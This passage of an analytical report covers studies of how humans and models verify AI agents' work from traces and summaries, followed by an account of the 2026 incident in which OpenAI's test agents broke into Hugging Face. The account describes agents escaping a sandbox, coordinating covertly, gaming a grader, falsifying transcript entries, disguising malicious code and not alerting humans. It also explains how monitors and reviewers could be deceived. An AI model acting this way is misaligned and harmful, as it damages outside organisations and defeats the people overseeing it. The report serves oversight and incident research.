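The participants in the first study worked for a large technology company. They were familiar with agents but had not used Magentic-UI before. Each of them ran three tasks at the same time:

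- Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to a shopping cart.
- Find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and save the names and links in an alphabetical file.
- Work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with day tickets for four visits.

Some runs ran out of time or hit technical problems. The rest ended like this:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong result |
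|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 1 |
| Recipes | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

These are failures of the person and the agent together, after the person had a chance to step in, so they don't show how many mistakes the agent made or what share people caught. The scoring was also fairly generous. Only one recipe list was fully correct, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not count three incomplete lists as wrong because the agent had reached them by a reasonable route.

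In the one pizza failure, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

The aquarium failures were harder to spot. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residency affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

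A list of actions is poorly suited to catching mistakes like these. When the agent missed recipes, it usually hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. The trace listed the steps the agent took, so a reader had to work out which step was missing.

Many participants looked closely at the trace only if the final answer seemed odd, and some had doubts but did not pursue them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Others knowingly accepted small errors. A participant who received five of the six recipes thought that was probably good enough, which may be true for someone planning a dinner.

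### Three shorter displays

Participants found the full display long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of condensing it:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, in which readers could click on names and actions to see the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed assumptions the agent had made, such as that nobody in the family would bring a guest.

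The researchers prepared these displays by hand, which let them test the designs before building software to generate them. If the agent wrongly stated in its trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers ticked the requirement anyway, as an automatic system probably would have.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, then reviewed finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct. They could also say they had too little information to tell, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

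| Display | Right judgement when the agent was wrong | Right judgement when the agent was correct | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but the comparison is weak. Each display was tested on its own three tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier. The percentages in the first column appear to represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Participants also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, so the extra checking may explain some of its advantage.

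The participants' written explanations are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly, and a flowchart doesn't show how it carried them out. Other participants trusted an answer because it came with evidence, even though they hadn't looked at every screenshot.

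With the process removed altogether, some participants couldn't tell how the items in the specification fitted together. On average, participants liked the original Magentic-UI display least of the four, but rated it the most useful for checking an answer.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence on the screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the result was unknown.

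Twelve new participants each reviewed eight answers from an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser to check it themselves.

They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published averages are detailed enough to work out where the difference came from:

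| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

So the new interface did not help people find more errors. Its small advantage came from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the old display.

The new interface did seem to help participants find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the old one. It also seemed to make them more confident when they missed an error, with an average rating of 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this confidence, since a wrongly ticked requirement looks the same as a correctly ticked one.

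Greater confidence is harmful in this situation because someone who feels sure about an answer has no reason to look at it again before buying tickets.

### How much 12 participants can establish

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as effect sizes. An effect size expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much the individual results vary. They used a version called Hedges' *g*:

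*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the standard deviation (the typical spread of the results), and *J* is a number just below 1 that corrects for small samples. For confidence after a missed error, the gap was 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18 points and the spread was about 1.34 points. Dividing the gap by the spread gives 0.88, which the correction lowers to the published 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

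A large effect in a small sample can be a fluke, so each effect size needs a confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Effect of the new interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
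| Time, when participants found an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when participants missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The claim that people found errors faster is therefore uncertain. Converted back into seconds, the interval runs from about 95 seconds faster to about 7 seconds slower.

Only the increase in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. That estimate is based on 22 missed errors. Each participant saw two wrong answers with each interface, so some people probably missed both and were counted twice, which would make the real uncertainty larger. The paper also reports nine such effects, and with that many comparisons one may look convincing by chance.

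The accuracy result is no firmer, because even if every answer were independent, 13 out of 24 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. In a study this small, an interface that helped people find many more errors could easily have produced the same result. Many participants also redid the task in their own browser, which may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar than they would be in everyday use.

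The study shows that attentive people with a full trace can miss many wrong answers. The participants knew their job was to judge the answers but still accepted 22 of the 48 wrong ones.

### HANSEL: evidence pages attached to an answer

A screenshot shows only what was on the screen at one moment. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system that opens the web pages behind an agent's answer so that the user can check them directly.

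Two researchers first went through 96 runs of a web agent and marked the steps that someone would need to verify the answer. The average run had 12.26 steps, and only 3.09 of them (about a quarter) were useful evidence. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and ordinary navigation, such as loading a home page.

HANSEL prepares the evidence after a run has ended:

1. A language model reads the user's request, the answer and the log, and picks the pages that the answer depends on.
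2. The software opens each page and repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, so that the page looks as it did to the agent.
3. It highlights the relevant parts in red.

In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applies the student filter and sorts by price, but searches in Highland Park, a different city. A summary could easily leave out the change of city. HANSEL shows the wrong city highlighted in the search box, where the user can correct it without setting up the rest of the search again.

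HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and 80.2% of the pages it picked were correct. A page it misses could be the one with the mistake on it. A live page may also have changed since the agent's visit, for example if someone has already rented the apartment.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of them wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and a simpler display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the step-by-step log. Participants had to submit the right answer, so they had to correct the agent's mistakes as well as notice them.

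| | Answer with source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Right submissions when the agent was correct | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Average time for right submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001) and is much better established than the one in the Magentic-UI study. Recordings of the sessions suggest that HANSEL saved time by letting participants check the agent's work without leaving the interface. They finished half of the successful checks that way, whereas with the simpler display they often repeated the agent's steps in their own browser.

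The difference in accuracy, 46 correct submissions against 42, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), but confidence still rose by more than a point. Zhang, Hwang and Nam noticed that some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted the result. They average confidence over right and wrong answers together, so it is unclear whether participants also became more confident in their mistakes, as users apparently did with Magentic-UI.

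Both studies suggest that better displays save time, but neither shows that they help people catch more errors. Participants did much better than Anthropic's testers did at permission prompts, but they had minutes for each answer and checking was their only task. Real users have other work to do and less reason to check an agent that is usually right.

HANSEL may be most useful when it finds no evidence pages to show. One agent that Zhang, Hwang and Nam examined had to find a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum in Philadelphia. It answered from "domain knowledge" rather than from any page it had visited. The answer might have been right, but the user would have seen from an empty set of evidence pages that nothing in the run supported it.

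### How much a final message leaves out

To measure how much a user misses by reading only the final message, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the 355,942 tool calls in their 5,851 coding sessions. Their main measure is omission, the share of logged actions that the message doesn't refer to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions the message refers to) / (all logged actions)

Suppose an agent reads six files, runs two searches, edits `dates.py` and runs the tests, for a total of ten actions. Its final message is "I fixed the date bug in `dates.py`, and all tests pass." The message refers to two of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

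In the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable message, the message left out 90.6% of the actions on average, mentioning about one in eleven.

The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a high omission score is almost inevitable and mostly reflects how short the messages are. A typical message contained four claims and a typical session 59 actions, so even if every claim matched a different action, the score would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A message that accurately stated "I read all six configuration files" would get credit for only one file.

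Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the message. They gave a language model only the message and asked it to list the types of action the message implied, without guessing at others. The six types were reading, writing, running commands, using the network, coordinating tasks and everything else. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the number in the log.

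The average F1 score was 0.202, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions. But F1 combines how much of the model's list was right with how much of the log it covered. If the model listed four actions, all of the right types, and the log had 36, F1 would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 36) = 0.2, although the list covered only a ninth of the log. And a reader who learns only that the agent wrote to a file still doesn't know which file or what it wrote.

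### When leaving something out is a fault

The eight actions missing from the message about `dates.py` were reads and searches, and most readers are better off without them. Magentic-UI's users complained that there was too much to read, and most of the steps in the HANSEL logs didn't help with checking the answer.

Suppose the agent read five files instead of six and also deleted `old_orders.csv`. If the message stays the same, omission is still 0.8, but the user doesn't know that a data file is gone. The formula gives the deletion the same weight as a routine search.

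A better measure would count only actions a user would want to know about, such as deletions, changes outside the project and departures from the request. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands, only 0.3% of all tool calls, that matched patterns for irreversible operations, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting a project's shared history. The share of these commands that agents mentioned in their final messages would be more useful than the overall omission rate.

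The overall omission rate is also not much of a warning sign. It was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Such changes are a rough measure of quality, because developers also change good code and leave undiscovered mistakes in place. Still, a user can't conclude much from an incomplete message, since nearly all messages are incomplete.

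Missing checks matter more, because about a third of the claims in the messages were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", which a logged edit can't confirm. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could mark an outcome claim when the log contains no action that verified it. In the `dates.py` example, the interface could link "all tests pass" to the test run, or flag the claim if the agent had never run the tests. This seems a good use of a log, because it directs the user to a few statements that need checking. But it depends on matching claims to actions correctly, which turned out to be difficult.

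### Why the study drew no conclusion about false claims

Some claims were easy to match because they named a file or command that also appeared in the log. For just over half of them, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a language model whether the log supported the claim. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
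|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. That is worse than it sounds, because two judges who gave these numbers of verdicts at random would agree about 45.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

(0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

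A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Most researchers would consider 0.185 too low to rely on.

The model also erred mostly in one direction, accepting 37 claims that the person found unsupported and rejecting only 7 that the person found supported. It judged 35.3% of all claims unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report this figure but don't base conclusions on it, and they suspect the true rate is higher because the model was so lenient. The hand-checked claims can't give a better estimate, because the researchers chose them to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all messages.

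The same leniency does not undermine the omission result, because if the model counts actions as mentioned when the messages did not mention them, measured omission is too low.

Many claims are evidently hard for people to sort into true and false, too. In an earlier round, the person checking could also call a claim partly supported, and 77% of the judgements were of that kind. Some claims cannot be settled from a log. For example, no record of past commands would have disproved the Replit agent's claim that rollback could not restore Lemkin's database.

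### Early tests of models as readers of traces

A language model can read a long trace much faster than a person, so developers would like to use one to find errors. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test of this, called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, the model has to name the agent that made the decisive error and the step where the error occurred.

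One study defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This error is hard to identify from a log because it depends on what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the main model in the test, named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

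Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times in a run, so a model can name the right agent and still pick the wrong step. An engineer who knows only the agent may still have to read dozens of steps.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 148 traces in an OpenTelemetry format, in which human annotators had marked 841 errors. For each error, the models had to give the span where it occurred and its category, such as a wrong choice of tool. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on traces of research tasks and 5.0% on traces of software tasks. Some traces were several times longer than the models could take in, and three of the models could not handle the software traces at all.

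A low TRAIL score doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed something dangerous. About 42% of the marked errors were problems with formatting or following instructions, and many of these had little effect. Two papers also disagree about what the combined score measures. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes it as the share of marked errors that the model finds, which false alarms don't lower. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the share of the model's reported errors that are correct, which false alarms would lower. Someone deciding whether to let a model review traces needs to know both how many of the errors it finds and how many of its reports are correct.

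These first scores come from models that are now well out of date, though some newer papers still use those models. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 143 of the TRAIL traces, giving it the name, status and attributes of each step. GPT-4o never picked the exact step that the paper counted as correct, and came within two steps in 18% of traces. Always guessing the middle of the trace would have found the exact step in 10% of research tasks and 3% of software tasks. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses GPT-4o by default. Results like these can show that one method beats another, but they are poor evidence of what current models can do.

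*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports better results on its own set of tests. Its method looks for evidence of each error and follows what happened to it later in the run. It correctly identified the critical step in 34.11% of cases on average, compared with 25.69% for asking the same model directly. On software tasks with about 120 steps per run, it was right 24.41% of the time. The tests differ too much from Who&When and TRAIL to show how far the field has progressed, but finding one exact step in a long run was evidently still hard.

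### AgentMonBench: finding the decisions a user should check

An overseer often doesn't need to know which step caused a failure. It may be more useful to know which of the agent's decisions to look at before accepting the work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this with a benchmark called AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 software examples:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers removed several requirements from a task description. The model has to find the places where the code settles a question that the description leaves open.
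- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in a program so that it no longer matched its description, but still passed its existing tests. The model has to find the changes.
- In FeedbackTrace, the model reads a real session between a developer and a coding agent, cut off just before the developer objected to something. It has to identify the decision that led to the objection.

Only FeedbackTrace gives the model a trace to read. In the other two sets, the model examines the finished code. SilentSwap still matters to anyone who relies on traces, because it shows that passing tests may be weak evidence that code is correct. In one example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct gives credit for similar meanings instead. A trace would show that the tests passed, even though the program's scores now meant something different.

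Sun and colleagues tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Given the original trace from FeedbackTrace, the best models identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of examples. This measure is lenient because a model needs only one correct piece and can find it while misunderstanding the decision.

The researchers then organised the trace before the model read it. Their software groups the entries into units, each with a user's request, the agent's actions and its response, and separates the current task from earlier ones. It follows fixed rules and does not use a language model. All eight models found evidence more often with the organised trace, and the best reached 61%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, from 48% to 60%.

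Finding the evidence did not always help a model explain the decision. With the organised trace, GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence in 58% of examples, up from 54%, but its score for describing the decision fell slightly, from 0.513 to 0.508. Two other language models judged the descriptions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had trouble with their automatic judge, so the evidence counts, which software computes by comparing identifiers, deserve more weight than the judges' scores.

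The models did worst on long traces, which are also the ones people most need help with. Across three of the models, the average rate of finding evidence in the original traces fell from 66.7% for the shortest third of inputs to 42.2% for the longest third. Organising the traces raised the rate for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

Another limitation of FeedbackTrace, which better models won't remove, is that its correct answers come from real users' objections, so it includes only decisions that somebody noticed. A model could find a serious problem the developer had overlooked and get no credit for it. A high score would show that a model can anticipate what users notice, which helps when they are too busy to read the trace, but not that it can find problems they miss.

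Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the review, and in none without it. In one task, a check of the connection to an outside service had passed, but the records contained only a stored response from an earlier request. With the review, Codex gave the user a useful warning that nobody had yet tested the live connection. Five chosen tasks can't show how often the review would help or raise needless alarms in ordinary work.

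## The agent break-ins of 2026: reconstructing events from logs

Participants in the Magentic-UI and HANSEL studies checked one agent's work at a time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, investigators had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done over several days. Two accounts came out on 26 August, OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

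METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, got onto the internet, and entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

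### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's report dates the main events:

- 12 May: An agent in a training run posts a message for other agents on the package server, asking for a missing file.
- About 26 May: An internal team sees an agent using this message board and notices forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and find the message board, but the on-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop.
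- 5 July: Another alert follows after the agents' heavy traffic makes the server unavailable. Responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI replaces the server.
- 7 July: Testing resumes. By the next day, agents have a new message board.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack.
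- 19 July: An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems leads responders to stop the ExploitGym runs.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face. It informs the public the next day.

So people at OpenAI had seen parts of the record three times before the July attack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly calls this a failure to act.

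The detection delay depends on what counts as detection. A team noticed the board about two weeks after the first message, but OpenAI took 69 days to understand that agents using such a board had attacked another company. The alert came eight days after the break-in itself, and OpenAI made the connection after nine.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first but didn't know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could still reconstruct much of what the agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) puts the number of recovered events at more than 17,000, and Dubach, in a blog post, adds up Hugging Face's daily totals and gets 17,613.

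Identifying the agents required combining records that the two companies had held separately for days. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

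### The surviving records

One of METR's two main sources was OpenAI's 20 July copy of the message board. It contained about 1.2 million entries, but agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, so METR counted a little over 70,000 separate messages and files. The working server no longer held messages from before 6 July because OpenAI had replaced the old server. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but METR's inquiry covered little of that earlier period.

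The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each recorded a single agent's tool calls, their results and the model's stated reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Most had gaps. When an agent's working environment restarted, the most recent part of its transcript was lost, and some transcripts stopped while the agent was still running.

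The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with none for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't recover the missing times in the time available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running the `date` command, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, it hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenTelemetry spans store start and end times by default, which would have made these estimates unnecessary.

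Even exact times need interpretation. OpenAI's table lists the first write to the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July, while METR puts the first message at about 23:00. Both are probably right, because METR found that the agent that started the main board had spent about seven hours making test entries before it wrote anything meant for a reader. A log of writes alone would make the messages appear to start about seven hours too early.

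### Choosing which transcripts to read

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so for METR's first two visits it searched for transcripts with signs of the break-in and supplied about 285. METR tested whether these were enough by picking messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could trace only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

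OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board and found 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. METR repeated its test with 100 new messages. This time it found the exact action behind 93 of them, and for six more it could identify the agent but not the action. Allowing for the gaps, METR believes it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

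METR could measure what was missing from the first set of transcripts because the board was a separate record of the same events. Without the board, that set might have seemed complete. The difference mattered because METR learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified some of the records.

METR's staff could not read millions of pages, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing. The staff checked samples by hand where they could. One reading agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, a reading agent did not make clear that an agent in the attack had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description.

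GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, though only about 5% of the agents ran on it. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. METR saw no sign that the agents it used to read the logs lied, but says it might not have noticed if they had. Using a different company's model to read the logs would at least have removed that particular worry.

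### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents falsified. In one test, the recorded command should have printed the word REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. The command had never run. Agents developed this ability because they thought an automated grader would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task honestly, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

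The cases METR found were all small, obvious experiments. But an early search for deception missed every one, and the later search missed at least one that METR already knew about. METR can't rule out more careful falsification, which would leave little for a reader to find.

The two reports are hard to reconcile here. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a log different from those transcripts, but neither report explains this.

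These agents had interfered with the harness, the software that ran their commands, so even its log was no longer independent of them. A tamper-evident log would not have solved the problem, because these entries were false when the software wrote them. Hugging Face's logs were useful partly because a different company had made them, although the agents had gained extensive access there too.

METR also looked for agents deleting or rewriting old entries. It saw many try but none succeed. But agents had administrator access to the package server before OpenAI copied the message board, so METR couldn't be certain that the copy was complete.

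### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The first number is fairly reliable because it comes from matching messages with transcripts. The second depends on a model's judgement of which agents had attacked Hugging Face or done something that clearly served the attack.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 agents understates the share that joined, because many of the rest had probably finished before the attack. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board shortly before the attack, over 90% took part.

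Investigators are less sure why the agents did it. OpenAI's report emphasises the agents' search for solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) similarly reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

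METR's evidence is a count of the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive in the agent's stated reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents expressed both of the first two motives, so the disagreement is about which mattered more. A model judged the main motive to be scoring for about 60 of them and solutions for about 30. METR did not have time to check those judgements closely and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

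METR's interpretation is still more convincing for the agents that joined later. Many were sure that their tasks had no solution, and they already knew how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success. They thought they still needed a way to make the code look honestly earned. The interest in Hugging Face had begun differently, with an agent that wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. The only evidence for all of this is the agents' stated reasoning.

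In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to join. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person but none did, so OpenAI could not have relied on the agents to report the attack.

METR's inquiry did not cover the earlier warnings, OpenAI's response or the training that had produced this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to also trace causes back to training, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has published its own analysis of the training, which says that some training runs had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. No outside investigator has confirmed this in either of the August reports.

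### Could anyone have approved these actions?

A person could not realistically have approved every action at this scale. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each would have needed more than 190 hours, and the agents took other actions too. Anthropic's testers became much worse at spotting dangerous commands after about 50 approval prompts.

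Human approval would have been realistic for a much smaller set of decisions, such as whether to let a test continue. OpenAI made two such decisions. On 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue, and on 7 July OpenAI approved a restart. The reports don't explain what the people who approved the restart knew. If they thought the problem was a faulty server, and not agents that had organised themselves, restarting would have seemed reasonable.

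Software can review more actions than people can. OpenAI offers its Codex customers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user. The ExploitGym runs didn't use this mode, but in preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it would also have flagged, which matters because the test itself consists of hacking. Agents that can make a transcript show one command while another runs might also deceive a reviewer that relies on the same information.

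One agent found that it could send email from a computer the agents had broken into, and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the other agents on the message board for consent. One refused on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea. The exchange worked as a kind of confirmation point, but no person took part, and other agents on the same board kept attacking Hugging Face.

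### How long other break-ins went unnoticed

The delay was much longer in the Medicare case. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled on 23 November, dates it to 19 June in Australian time. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review older activity. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

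OpenAI knew after at most 55 of those days and chose to wait for the remaining 29 or more. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Automatic monitoring could have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but more logging would not have shortened the wait that followed.

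More time passed after OpenAI sent its email, which went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told Australia's cyber-security agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the access.

In this case the developer, OpenAI, noticed the breach first, though the evidence had been in its records for weeks before anyone looked. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email.

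Much less is known about two other companies' incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into outside organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the breaches occurred during misconfigured tests and dated back to April. In September, Google confirmed a breach from May.

| | Action | Developer found out | Developer told the affected party | Public learned |
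|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's breach | May | Unknown | Unknown | By September |

An estimated three to four months passed between the earliest of Anthropic's breaches and its publication, and about four months for Google's. The detection time is unknown for both. Either company might have found the problem within a day and spent the rest of the time investigating, or found it just before the announcement. It is also unclear whether the developers or the affected organisations noticed first, and what records anyone had at the time.

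These cases include only break-ins that somebody eventually found, so they can't show how long agent break-ins usually go unnoticed. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That is more reassuring if Anthropic had searched its old records thoroughly.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' stated reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on its own staff's coding agents. It has now extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. The monitors also examine tool calls, and OpenAI aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes after worrying activity is detected.

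The rules for responding to alerts may matter more, since the run continued after the June alert. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down a whole category of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It has begun to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a pause.

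OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar one. A day's warning is also less than the two weeks OpenAI had from its June alert.

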